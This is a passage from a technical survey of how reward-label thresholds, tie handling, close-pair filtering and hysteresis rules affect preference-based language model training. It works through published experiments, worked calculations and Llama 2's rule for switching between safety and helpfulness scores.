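M(t) = 1 if rₜ > b + δ,

M(t) = 0 if b − δ ≤ rₜ ≤ b + δ,

M(t) = −1 if rₜ < b − δ.

The middle range is meant to stop small changes in reward from moving tokens back and forth between good and bad. The rule is a deadband without hysteresis, because its output depends only on rₜ, b and δ, not on earlier outputs. With b = 0 and δ = 0.25, a token with a reward of 0.1 gets 0 whether the previous token got 1 or −1. A real Schmitt trigger would repeat the previous output, giving 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. The batch average makes each token's class depend slightly on the other tokens' rewards, but not on their classes.

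The −1 also causes a problem in the PPO formula, which multiplies each token's contribution by the mask. If a token with a mask value of −1 has a negative advantage, the multiplication would reinforce it, even though the mask identified it as bad. Either the −1 is only a label, or the experiments used the first mask, whose values are 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues do not say which mask they used.

### Results with masked tokens

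Tan and colleagues tested masking with three training methods on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, using 14,000 safety examples mixed with about 260,000 general ones. The third method, rejection sampling, fine-tunes a model on selected answers. The first three columns give the share of responses that GPT-4 judged harmless. The "natural" prompts are difficult requests from users of a search app.

| Method | Natural prompts | Malicious intent | Harmful terms | General ability |
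|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.5450 | 0.6485 | 0.5690 | 0.7945 |
| DPO | 0.7525 | 0.9040 | 0.7050 | 0.8026 |
| DPO, masked | 0.9020 | 0.9630 | 0.7290 | 0.8044 |
| PPO | 0.7650 | 0.9145 | 0.7100 | 0.7923 |
| PPO, masked | 0.9125 | 0.9720 | 0.7350 | 0.8110 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.7425 | 0.8925 | 0.7050 | 0.7861 |
| Rejection sampling, masked | 0.9070 | 0.9660 | 0.7400 | 0.8052 |

With all three methods, masking eliminated at least 60% of the unsafe responses to natural prompts. It helped much less with harmful terms, which Tan and colleagues attribute to missing knowledge. Masking cannot teach a model that a word refers to a dangerous drug. When they let the model trained with masked DPO look up information and reflect on the risks, its score for harmful terms rose from 0.7290 to 0.9010.

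The gains in general ability are less certain. Most of PPO's improvement comes from one programming test, on which masked DPO did worse than ordinary DPO. The published results for two of the reasoning tests are identical for every model, probably because of a copying error.

These experiments don't show whether the neutral zone helped. Tan and colleagues give no value for δ and report no run that varies it. Setting δ to zero would leave a single threshold, so comparing that setting with several larger values would isolate the neutral zone's effect. The whole gain may come from masking itself, since the first mask also directs training towards the best parts of good answers and the worst parts of bad ones. They also don't measure how often tokens change class, so their claim that the neutral zone makes the classification more stable is untested.

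Masking improved safety on natural prompts by about 15 percentage points with both DPO and PPO. The rewards came from a reward model for PPO and rejection sampling but from human annotators for DPO, which suggests that filtering out reward model noise was not the main benefit.

### Three ways to handle a tie

When an annotator finds two answers equally good, a developer can demand a choice anyway, discard the pair, or train the reward model on the tie. These options have different effects on the score gap d = r(a) − r(b). Let the label z be 1 if answer a is better, 0 if b is better and ½ for a tie. The usual reward model loss then becomes

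L = −z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d),

and its slope is σ(d) − z. A negative slope means that training widens the gap in favor of a, and a positive one means that training shifts the gap towards b.

Suppose the reward model currently prefers a by d = 2:

| Treatment of the pair | Slope | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator has to choose and picks a | −0.12 | Grows |
| Annotator has to choose and picks b | 0.88 | Shrinks quickly |
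| Tie | 0.38 | Shrinks |
| Discarded | 0 | None |

If annotators choose at random when they have no preference, the slopes of the two forced labels average 0.38, the same as the tie's slope. Forced choices then train the reward model to score the two answers equally, but with more noise. If annotators tend to pick the longer answer, forced choices train the reward model to score longer answers higher. Discarding the pair avoids that error but does not close an existing gap between the two scores. A tie label directly trains the model to close the gap, so it is the only one of the three options that reliably trains against oversensitivity.

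### Tied pairs in reward model training

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove that finer labels leave the expected loss unchanged if they are correct on average. Finer labels help by lowering variance, which lets a reward model learn more from a limited dataset.

To test this, they used a reward model with 27 billion parameters to estimate how likely people were to prefer each answer in a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, then drew artificial labels from these probabilities. If 70% of people would prefer answer a, a two-level label favors a 70% of the time and b 30% of the time. A three-level label favors a 40% of the time and is a tie 60% of the time. If a label favoring a counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a label favoring b as 0, both kinds of label average 0.7. The three-level label has a variance of 0.06 instead of 0.21, and it never favors the less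 popular answer.

They trained two small reward models on each kind of label. These are the accuracies on RewardBench, a benchmark with pairs from other sources, averaged over five runs:

| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels, including ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding ties closed 66% of the gap between two-level labels and exact probabilities for Llama and 75% for Gemma. Going from three levels to five added less than one point.

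In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties:

| Share of ties | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

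Replacing up to three-quarters of the clear preferences with ties improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset by 0.4 to 1.7 points. RewardBench results rose three times and fell three times. Every tie in these experiments replaced a clear preference, whereas a developer who discards ties usually has fewer pairs left, so even an unchanged result would favor keeping them. Training on ties alone fails because a reward model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

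Ties had a larger effect on the size of the score gaps. Without ties, the loss on held-out pairs was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma. A reward model that gave all answers the same score would have a loss of 0.69. Both reward models did worse than this, even though they ranked most pairs correctly, because they were far too confident. With 25% to 75% ties, the loss fell to between 0.33 and 0.61.

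The ties in these experiments came from a larger reward model, not from people, so if that model wrongly labeled two answers as equal, the smaller models learned the same mistake. Human annotators may also mark ties less consistently than a formula does.

### A neutral zone in the preference model

Instead of giving ties a label of ½, a developer can build a neutral zone into the statistical model of how people choose. In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold α. The probabilities are then

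P(a wins) = σ(d − α) and P(b wins) = σ(−d − α),

with the rest going to ties. If α is 1.1, equal answers tie half the time, answers with a gap of 1 tie 42% of the time, and answers with a gap of 3 tie 11% of the time. This works like a deadband with soft edges.

Chen, Yang and colleagues added this model to DPO in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). For their translation experiments, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair. Ordinary DPO did worse when they included the tied pairs, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, than when they discarded them. The version with a neutral zone could use the tied pairs without this loss in quality. The same was true for summaries.

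Training on ties also kept the policy closer to its starting model. If people like two answers equally, DPO's ideal policy keeps the odds between them the same as in the starting model, so ties work much like a KL penalty. These experiments support keeping ties in the training data to limit drift, but not to improve quality.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses the same kind of model to train reward models, and *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses it for video generation. *Reward Lightning* reports that a standard reward model often gives tied videos quite different scores, while the version with ties gives them similar scores and still separates clear winners from losers. Its neutral zone is wide enough that two equally good videos tie two-thirds of the time.

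Liu and colleagues object that α is an extra setting to tune, and that tuning becomes harder when annotators can also choose grades such as "slightly better". A label of ½ requires no such setting. They also argue that a reward model has to capture people's preferences but need not predict how often they will declare a tie.

### Learned thresholds

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, avoid this tuning by learning the thresholds together with the reward model. They used HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets in which annotators compared answers on a seven-level scale from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). Six thresholds divide the possible score gaps into seven intervals, and the middle interval is the tie. If ζₖ is the upper limit of a level, the model assumes that

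P(level is k or lower) = σ(ζₖ − d).

The version that generally worked best has thresholds that are symmetric around zero. With one threshold on each side, it is the same as Rao and Kupper's model.

Training needs a penalty to keep the thresholds from growing indefinitely. Suppose the tie interval runs from −1 to 1 and a tied pair has a score gap of 0. The model gives a tie a 46% probability. If all scores and thresholds become ten times as large, every pair stays in the same interval, but the probability of a tie rises to 99.99% and the loss falls. In a run without the penalty, the thresholds grew throughout training. Because the scale of the scores can differ between training runs, a fixed band chosen for one reward model may not suit even another version of the same model.

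Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on each dataset and compared their method with three simpler ways of using the grades, such as giving strong preferences more weight. Across two benchmarks, the symmetric version of their method had the best overall score in 7 of 12 comparisons, and at least one simpler method beat it in the other five. The experiments used one random seed, so the results support only a modest advantage for learned thresholds.

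Their comparison with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model looks more impressive. Errors on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282, and the average margin by which a worse answer outscored a better one fell from 3.8 to 0.5. However, the penalty on the thresholds also keeps the scores small, so part of the second improvement may only reflect a change of scale, which GRPO's group normalization would cancel.

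Fitting thresholds after training worked much less well than learning them during training. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to the score gaps of three finished reward models. On new pairs, these models predicted the exact level 11% to 16% of the time, while random guessing among the seven levels would be right 14% of the time. The model that learned its thresholds during training was right 30% of the time and within one level 73% of the time. A developer who applies a deadband to an existing reward model may therefore have trouble finding one that matches what people judge to be a tie.

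The learned thresholds also tolerated some kinds of label error. Shifting every label by one level left the RewardBench average between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels, because the thresholds could adapt to the shift. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random gave a result that matched clean labels. Neither test covers a preference for a property of the text, such as length. Thresholds on score gaps cannot remove such a preference. Afsharrad et al. and Liu et al. tested only reward models, so it is unknown whether policies trained on those models' scores would be harder to mislead.

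### Discarding pairs with small score gaps

Other researchers remove close pairs from the data. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, first trained a reward model on all their pairs and then kept only those with the largest absolute score gaps. They trained a new reward model on these pairs and used it to train a policy with PPO. They also tested the same idea with DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the preferred answers in the dataset:

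| Policy and method | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps | Share kept for largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B, PPO | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B, PPO | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B, PPO | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

Filtering helped in all four cases. The results are somewhat inflated because Lin and colleagues tried several subset sizes and reported the best one, but they did the same for random subsets. Removing too many pairs made the policies worse again, perhaps because they learned too simple a preference from the remaining pairs.

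A check with GPT-4 suggests that filtering helped because many labels on close pairs may have been little better than random. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers in each of 512 pairs 12 times. Its verdict was the same every time for less than 40% of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest gaps, and for more than 50% in the fifth with the largest. Its agreement with the dataset's labels was below 50% in the first group and 83% in the second.

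The filtered reward models were about as accurate as the others on test data. They did better on "calibrated accuracy", but this measure is the average of σ(d), which rises whenever a reward model becomes more confident, whether or not the confidence is justified. The policies' win rates are therefore better evidence for filtering.

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compares three sets of 5,000 pairs each, with score gaps of 1, 2, and 3 or more. Sets with larger gaps consistently produced better models. The paper's explanation is that a language model judge sometimes makes mistakes, and a small mistake can reverse a close pair but not a clear one.

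The largest possible score gap is not always best. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 answers per prompt and built DPO pairs from different parts of the score distribution. The best pairs usually combined an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two below it. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these pairs led to a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than the usual pairing of a high-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Pairs with small gaps did poorly but did not make the policy worse than its starting model.

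A gap also depends on the model that measures it. *Less is More* (2025) combines gaps from several sources and gives a pair low priority if any source shows only a small gap. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports that gaps alone are not enough, because models trained on pairs with high average quality did better than models trained without a quality filter.

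### Useful information in close pairs

Labels on close pairs are weak evidence of which answer is better, but they measure the size of the gap more precisely than labels on clear pairs do. If the true gap in scores, d, is 0.2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that an annotator picks the better answer only 55% of the time, compared with 95% for a gap of 3. But the precision of one label as a measure of the gap is proportional to σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which is about 0.25 for the close pair and 0.05 for the clear one. Close pairs are therefore useful for teaching a reward model how far apart scores should be, as long as the labels are not biased.

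*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) appears to provide direct evidence for keeping close pairs. Across four datasets, reward models and policies trained on only the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps beat those trained on all the data in more than 67.5% of cases. Qi and colleagues argue that small gaps produce stronger updates. The weight on a pair's update is σ(−d), where d is the gap, so a gap of 0 has a weight of 0.5 and a gap of 3 has a weight of 0.05.

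But they use a signed gap, which is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer, computed with a separate model already trained with DPO. A pair with a gap of −3, where this model scores the rejected answer much higher, therefore ranks below a pair with a gap of 0. If the model scores the rejected answer higher in more than 10% of pairs, the selected tenth contains only such pairs and no ties. Lin and colleagues' filter uses the absolute gap, so it would also keep a pair at −3 but discard one near 0. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to.

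Qi and colleagues show that difficult pairs can be valuable, but not that close pairs are. When a label disagrees with the selecting model, the label may be right and the model mistaken, or the label may be wrong, and wrong labels also produce strong updates. The experiments with explicit ties are better evidence that close pairs are useful, because their labels don't mark either answer as better.

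Discarding close pairs could matter more with GRPO than in these experiments, which used PPO or DPO. A reward model trained only on clear preferences has not been directly trained to give equally good answers similar scores, and GRPO's group normalization enlarges small differences between those scores.

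## Rules that remember their previous output

A rule with hysteresis needs a previous output to repeat, but in PPO and GRPO a newly generated answer has none, because the reward model scores each answer once and the next batch contains different answers.

Hysteresis needs something that persists. Answers in a fixed dataset return every epoch (one full pass through the data), and a judge could rescore them each time. Prompts also return, so a training program can record whether each one is in use or set aside. Training settings, such as the size of the KL penalty, last for the whole run.

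No published experiment appears to have tested hysteresis on reward labels in language model training. Eight literature searches up to December 2026, seven of arXiv and one of the web, found none. The token mask named after the Schmitt trigger is not an example, because it stores no output. The available evidence comes from calculations and from experiments that used memory for other purposes.

### A stored answer with a noisy label

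Suppose a stored answer deserves a score of 0.3, and a prompted judge scores it once per epoch with independent, normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The cut-off is 0, so the correct label is "good". A single threshold gives that label with probability Φ(0.3), or 62%. The label changes from one epoch to the next with probability 2 × 0.62 × 0.38, or 47%.

Now replace the threshold with a pair at −1 and +1. A "bad" label becomes "good" only if the score exceeds 1, which has probability p = 24.2%. A "good" label becomes "bad" only if the score falls below −1, which has probability q = 9.7%. In the long run,

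share of epochs with the label "good" = p / (p + q) = 71%

share of epochs in which the label changes = 2pq / (p + q) = 14%.

A wrong "bad" label lasts 1/p epochs on average, or about four, a delay like the one in industrial alarms. The next table compares several rules for the same answer:

| Rule | Labeled good | Label changes | Average length of a wrong label (epochs) | New scores per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
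| Threshold at 0 | 62% | 47% | 1.6 | 1 |
| Hysteresis, −0.5 and +0.5 | 67% | 28% | 2.4 | 1 |
| Hysteresis, −1 and +1 | 71% | 14% | 4.1 | 1 |
| Hysteresis, −2 and +2 | 81% | 1.7% | 22 | 1 |
| Average of four new scores, threshold at 0 | 73% | 40% | 1.4 | 4 |
| Average of the last four scores, threshold at 0 | 73% | 19% | 2.9 | 1 |

The widest gap, with thresholds at −2 and +2, has the best long-run figures (the first two columns), but its labels change slowly. An answer that starts with the label "bad" still has it 80% of the time after five epochs.

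Averaging four new scores is right slightly more often than hysteresis at ±1, but it takes four times as many calls to the judge. Averaging the last four scores needs no extra calls. It also uses memory, but stores scores instead of a label. The label changes a little more often and mistakes end sooner than with hysteresis at ±1.

A developer can also average all the scores so far. The label is then right 83% of the time in the tenth epoch and 95% in the thirtieth. Hysteresis at ±1 never exceeds 71%, because it retains only which threshold the earlier scores crossed last.

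### Why stable labels may not help training

Each start wears out a furnace a little, so a thermostat that switches less often reduces wear. A label change does no comparable damage in training. If an answer is "good" in one epoch and "bad" in the next, the two updates roughly cancel, provided the policy has changed little in between. The total effect of the labels over the run matters more than how often they change.

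If "good" counts as +1 and "bad" as −1, the stored answer's labels over 20 epochs average 0.24 with a single threshold and 0.43 with hysteresis at ±1. The standard deviations between runs are 0.22 and 0.42, so the average is 1.1 standard deviations above zero with the threshold and 1.0 with hysteresis. For the raw scores, the average is 1.3 standard deviations above zero.

Hysteresis makes the correct label more common, but its mistakes last for several epochs and so cancel out less. This turns some of the rescoring noise into a temporary fixed error that a policy could learn from.

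Hysteresis does not protect against a fixed bias in the judge. Suppose an answer deserves a score of −0.3, but the judge has a fixed bias of +0.6 towards it. Its scores again average 0.3, so the figures in the table still apply, but "good" is now the wrong label. Hysteresis at ±1 gives the wrong label 71% of the time, compared with 62% for the single threshold.

An ordinary reward model gives a stored answer the same score every time, so hysteresis has almost no effect. With switching thresholds at −1 and +1, an answer that scores 0.3 keeps its starting label for the whole run. If a threshold at 0 sets the starting labels, hysteresis leaves them unchanged. The rule could make a difference only if the developer used a judge whose scores vary or retrained the reward model during the run.

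### Rewards that depend on history

A rule with memory can also give the same answer different rewards. Suppose two copies of the stored answer start with different labels and the judge scores each copy independently. After three epochs with thresholds at ±1, the copy that started as "good" is labeled "good" 80% of the time, compared with 51% for the copy that started as "bad". The gap shrinks to less than two percentage points after ten epochs, but a short training run may end before then.

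A rule that remembers its previous output can rank a worse answer above a better one. If an answer that deserves −0.2 starts as "good" and one that deserves 0.2 starts as "bad", one rescoring leaves the worse answer labeled "good" 79% of the time and the better one 21% of the time. To explain an answer's reward, a developer would need the whole sequence of scores, not just the text and the latest score.

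Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) tested a related idea for preference pairs in *Sail into the Headwind*. They were concerned that one unlucky label on a pair that is rare in the data can teach the policy to avoid a good answer. Their method therefore changes the stored labels during training so that pairs with untrustworthy labels gradually lose influence.

These labels change gradually and have no thresholds, so this is not hysteresis. The full method, POWER-DL, improved on DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, two tests of chatbot quality. It also uses a new training objective, so the changing labels are only part of the difference between the methods.

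### Switching between a student and a teacher

Hysteresis has improved language model training in a different role, deciding which of two models acts. In on-policy distillation, a small student model carries out tasks and learns to match a larger teacher's word probabilities. In long tasks, the student's mistakes can lead to situations unfamiliar to the teacher, which makes the teacher's guidance less reliable. *DASH-OPD* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lets the teacher take over for some turns and then returns control to the student.

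After each student turn, the program measures how much more probable the student's action was under the student than under the teacher. It standardizes this number using earlier student turns in the same task and adds it to a running total, which cannot fall below zero. The teacher takes over when the total exceeds a threshold. During teacher turns, a second total tracks whether the two models are getting closer, and the student resumes when that total exceeds a second threshold.

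For tasks of up to 30 turns, the first threshold is 3. Three student turns each 1.1 standard deviations above the usual disagreement would exceed it, and so would one turn 3.1 above. The second threshold is 1, and the teacher always acts for at least two turns. The teacher can also take over if the student gets stuck repeating itself.

Xia and colleagues trained two Qwen3 students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on simulated shopping, household and science tasks. They compared the method with Guided-OPD, which picks the acting model at random for each turn and gradually phases out the teacher. They also tested a version that reacts to single turns instead of running totals:

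| Student and method | Shopping score | Household tasks completed | Science score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, Guided-OPD | 33.2 | 28.5% | 32.1 |
| 1.7B, DASH-OPD with single turns | 35.9 | 28.8% | 34.0 |
| 1.7B, DASH-OPD | 43.5 | 32.9% | 38.5 |
| 4B, Guided-OPD | 35.8 | 33.6% | 46.1 |
| 4B, DASH-OPD with single turns | 34.1 | 35.0% | 45.4 |
| 4B, DASH-OPD | 42.8 | 41.2% | 51.0 |

DASH-OPD switched between the models 49% to 74% less often than Guided-OPD. This is weak evidence about hysteresis, because almost any rule that keeps the same model in control for several turns will switch less often than a random draw.

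The single-turn version is more informative, but it also tracks which model is in control and uses separate conditions for switching in each direction. Its lower scores therefore show the value of collecting evidence over several turns, but they don't isolate the effect of having two thresholds. Removing the two-turn minimum for the teacher lowered all six results by 0.9 to 3.3 points, which suggests that staying with one model for a while helps. Each result comes from a single random seed.

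Unlike the answers in a GRPO group, the turns of a task have a natural order, so "previous output" has a clear meaning.

### Switching between two routes

de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, used hysteresis to protect a trained policy from noisy measurements. In one of their two simulated tasks, a vehicle has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. A policy trained with DQN steers left if the vehicle's measured sideways position is above zero and right if it is below. Near zero, noise keeps reversing the decision, and the vehicle can drive straight into the obstacle.

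The HyRL method first finds the region where a small change in position reverses the policy's choice. It then divides the space into two parts that overlap there and trains a separate policy for each part. A stored variable q records which policy is active and changes only when the vehicle leaves that policy's part. The overlap has to be wider than the expected noise.

In the second task, a controller moved a point around a circle to a target. One policy covered angles from 0 to 1.13π and the other from 0.87π to 2π, so they overlapped by 0.26π (about 47 degrees). The noise was 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). Starting opposite the target, an ordinary PPO policy got stuck, while HyRL reached the target. In the obstacle task, the DQN policy crashed when it started from the middle position, and HyRL avoided that crash.

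From some starting points, the initial value of q decided which way HyRL went. This did no harm, because both routes lead to the target and the only serious mistake is switching back and forth. For a reward label, one choice is usually wrong, so sticking with the first is much less valuable. HyRL also applies its memory to the policy's actions and leaves the rewards unchanged.

For a similar reason, *Eureka* (2026) proposes two thresholds for a system of AI agents that switches between a general mode and a specialized one based on a noisy estimate of which will cost less.

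*Dynamical Priors as a Training Objective in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small agent to resist reversals. The agent learns partly from a slowly changing state with hysteresis, but has the same reward and policy network as an ordinary agent.

### Training settings that stay put

PPO came with an optional rule that works much like a thermostat. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested a version with a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy before and after each update. After an update with divergence d, the rule changes the size of the penalty, β:

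- If d is more than 1.5 times the target, double β.
- If d is less than the target divided by 1.5, halve β.
- Otherwise, leave β unchanged.

With a target of 0.01, the neutral band runs from 0.0067 to 0.015. Suppose β starts at 1 and four updates have divergences of 0.02, 0.012, 0.005 and 0.012. β then becomes 2, 2, 1 and 1. A divergence of 0.012 leaves β at 2 the first time and at 1 the second, so the value of β inside the band depends on earlier updates. β can keep doubling or halving, unlike a thermostat's output, which switches between fixed "on" and "off" levels.

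On seven simulated robot tasks, the best version of this rule averaged 0.74, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The best fixed penalty averaged 0.72, and PPO's usual limit on changes in probability averaged 0.82. Schulman and colleagues report that the results were not very sensitive to the values 1.5 and 2, but they did not test the rule without a neutral band. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) reuses the rule with a target of 0.02 and keeps β between 0.01 and 5.

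A different controller became common for language models. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes a version, adopted from earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues, that has no neutral band. It multiplies β by 1 + 0.2e, where e is the divergence's relative distance from its target, limited to ±0.2. A divergence 10% above the target raises β by 2%, and no step can change β by more than 4%. Noise keeps moving β slightly, but one unusual batch has little effect, so small steps are an alternative to a neutral band in noisy settings.

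Frequent changes to the reward itself may be more harmful. In *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt*, a 2026 paper on satellite scheduling, a language model changed the weights of different goals in the reward 9 or 10 times in 500,000 training steps, compared with 5 or 6 times for a small neural network, and some runs collapsed. Limiting the size of the small network's weights did not help, and the paper concludes that consistency matters more than size. Hysteresis could prevent some of these changes, but it would also keep bad weights in place for longer.

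Training itself can show hysteresis, so a problem caught late can take a stronger correction than it would have taken to prevent. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) simulates a policy that earns rewards for agreeing with its own other answers and can collapse to giving only one answer. To encourage exploration, the simulation moves a small share of each answer's probability to each of two neighboring answers at every step. With 128 possible answers, a share of 2.4% prevented collapse, but freeing a policy that had already collapsed took 3.8%. The difference disappeared with Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each parameter, so it may not affect most language model training.

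### Prompts that leave and return

A training program can also store which prompts are currently useful. *Not All Prompts Are Equal* (2026) sets aside prompts with low estimated value, checks them again from time to time and brings them back if the estimate rises above a threshold. A prompt that was too hard can become useful as the policy improves. Each prompt keeps its status between checks, so brief changes in the estimate have no effect.

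Other programs wait for repeated evidence, like the delay timer in an industrial alarm. In *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training temporarily drops a set of practice tasks after five steps without a success, five steps at maximum difficulty or ten steps without a rise in difficulty. *MAESTRO* (2025) raises the difficulty of a simulated environment only after two good periods in a row but lowers it after one bad period. *RLVE* (2025) waits until it has a minimum number of answers at the current difficulty, raises the upper difficulty limit by one level if enough are correct, and starts counting again.

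Mistakes about prompts are usually less harmful than mistakes about rewards. If noise keeps a useful prompt out of training for a while, the policy loses some practice, whereas a wrong label that persists because of noise trains the policy in the wrong direction every epoch. It is therefore safer to try hysteresis on prompts than on labels. However, none of these methods was compared with an otherwise identical version that used a single threshold and no waiting period.

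### Hysteretic methods without switching

Some reinforcement learning methods are called hysteretic because they respond differently to good and bad news. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, introduced the idea in 2007 for teams of agents that cannot see each other's choices. An agent may choose the best action and still be punished because a teammate made a mistake. Each agent therefore updates its estimate Q of an action's value with two learning rates:

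Q ← Q + αδ if δ ≥ 0, and Q ← Q + βδ if δ < 0,

where δ is the reward minus the current estimate and β is smaller than α. There are no separate thresholds for switching up and down, and the choice of learning rate depends only on the current sign of δ.

In a game where two agents get a severe penalty for failing to coordinate, ordinary Q-learning found the best pair of actions in 12.1% of trials, and the hysteretic version found it in 99.5%. A version that ignored all results that were worse than expected found it in 95.8%. But in a second game, with two equally good pairs, that version succeeded in only 50.6% of trials, compared with 99.8% for the hysteretic version.

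The two rates make random rewards look better than they are. If an action pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, its average value is 0, but with the rates used in these games, α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the estimate settles around 0.82. An action that always pays 0.5 would look worse, although it is better on average. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also notes that hysteretic learners tend towards poor policies when random rewards are misleading. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) recommends the two rates for the narrower purpose of reducing the influence of other agents' exploration.

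*HPO* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) brought the name "hysteretic" to GRPO. Its method, Hysteretic Policy Optimization, multiplies negative advantages by a weight between 0 and 1 and leaves positive ones unchanged. It is meant for hard tasks, where most answers fail and negative advantages far outnumber positive ones. It also stops dividing by the group's standard deviation and changes how an answer's length affects its update.

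A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to diagnose faults in mobile networks, with a reward of 1 for the right diagnosis and 0 otherwise. When negative advantages had a weight of 1, the same as positive ones, the final reward was 0.72, about the same as GRPO's 0.73. Lowering the weight to 0.6 raised the reward to 0.83, and adapting it to the share of positive advantages raised the reward to 0.84. With a weight of 0, the reward was 0.71 and the answers shrank to an average of 16 tokens. The improvement therefore came mainly from reducing the negative advantages without removing them.

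These rewards came from an exact check, so the experiment does not show how the method handles noisy scores. With a noisy judge, it could favor one of two equally good answers because that answer's scores vary more. If an answer is average and its advantage has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, a weight of 0.6 raises its average advantage from 0 to 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it rises only to 0.016.

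## Evidence from production language models

Most of the experiments so far used small models and short runs, but the best of them changed one thing at a time. Companies that release language models work at a larger scale and usually describe one finished model, after changing many things at once. Their reports can show which rule a company used and why, but seldom that the rule helped, because nobody trained the same model without it.

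### Llama 2's switch between two scores

An early disclosed threshold appears in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's description of its chat models. Because helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, Meta trained a separate reward model for each, with scores between 0 and 1. It also tagged prompts that might draw unsafe answers. For training with PPO, it combined the two scores as follows:

- Use the safety score if the prompt has a tag or if the safety score is below 0.15.
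- Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

Meta then applied the logit function, log[s / (1 − s)], and whitened the results, which means shifting and rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward therefore stays continuous, and the threshold only decides which score to use. These are the results for five answers to untagged prompts:

| Safety score | Helpfulness score | Score used | Logit, before whitening |
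|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 | −1.82 |
| 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.14 | −1.82 |
| 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.94 |

A helpful answer's reward rises sharply when its safety score goes from 0.14 to 0.16, but further increases in safety add nothing. If the safety model has a fixed error, such as a bonus of 0.02 for a stock disclaimer, an answer just below the threshold can get the full increase by adding the disclaimer. An unhelpful answer's reward falls when its safety score rises past the threshold. Blending the two scores gradually between safety scores of 0.10 and 0.20 would shrink the jump. The helpful answers with safety scores of 0.14 and 0.16 would then get rewards of 0.44 and 0.60 instead of 0.14 and 0.90.

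On Meta's safety test set, the threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so 89% of the answers below 0.15 were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe answers scored 0.15 or higher. On an untagged prompt, unsafe answers that score 0.15 or higher get their helpfulness score with no safety deduction.

Precision also depends on how common unsafe answers are. If half of the test answers were unsafe, these figures imply that the threshold wrongly caught about 7% of the safe ones. At that rate, if perhaps 5% of ordinary answers are unsafe, about 70% of the ordinary answers it caught would be safe. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe answers but also more safe ones, the same trade-off as in setting an industrial alarm limit.

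Meta's reward models were also least reliable on pairs where annotators saw little or no clear difference between the answers. On its own test set, the helpfulness model matched the annotators' choice on 80.7% of pairs where they rated the preferred answer "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those rated "negligibly better" or "unsure". For the safety model, the figures were 94.3% and 55.3%. These results fit the case for ignoring small score differences, although annotators also agreed less with each other on close pairs, so some of the errors may be in the labels.

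### Grades from language model judges

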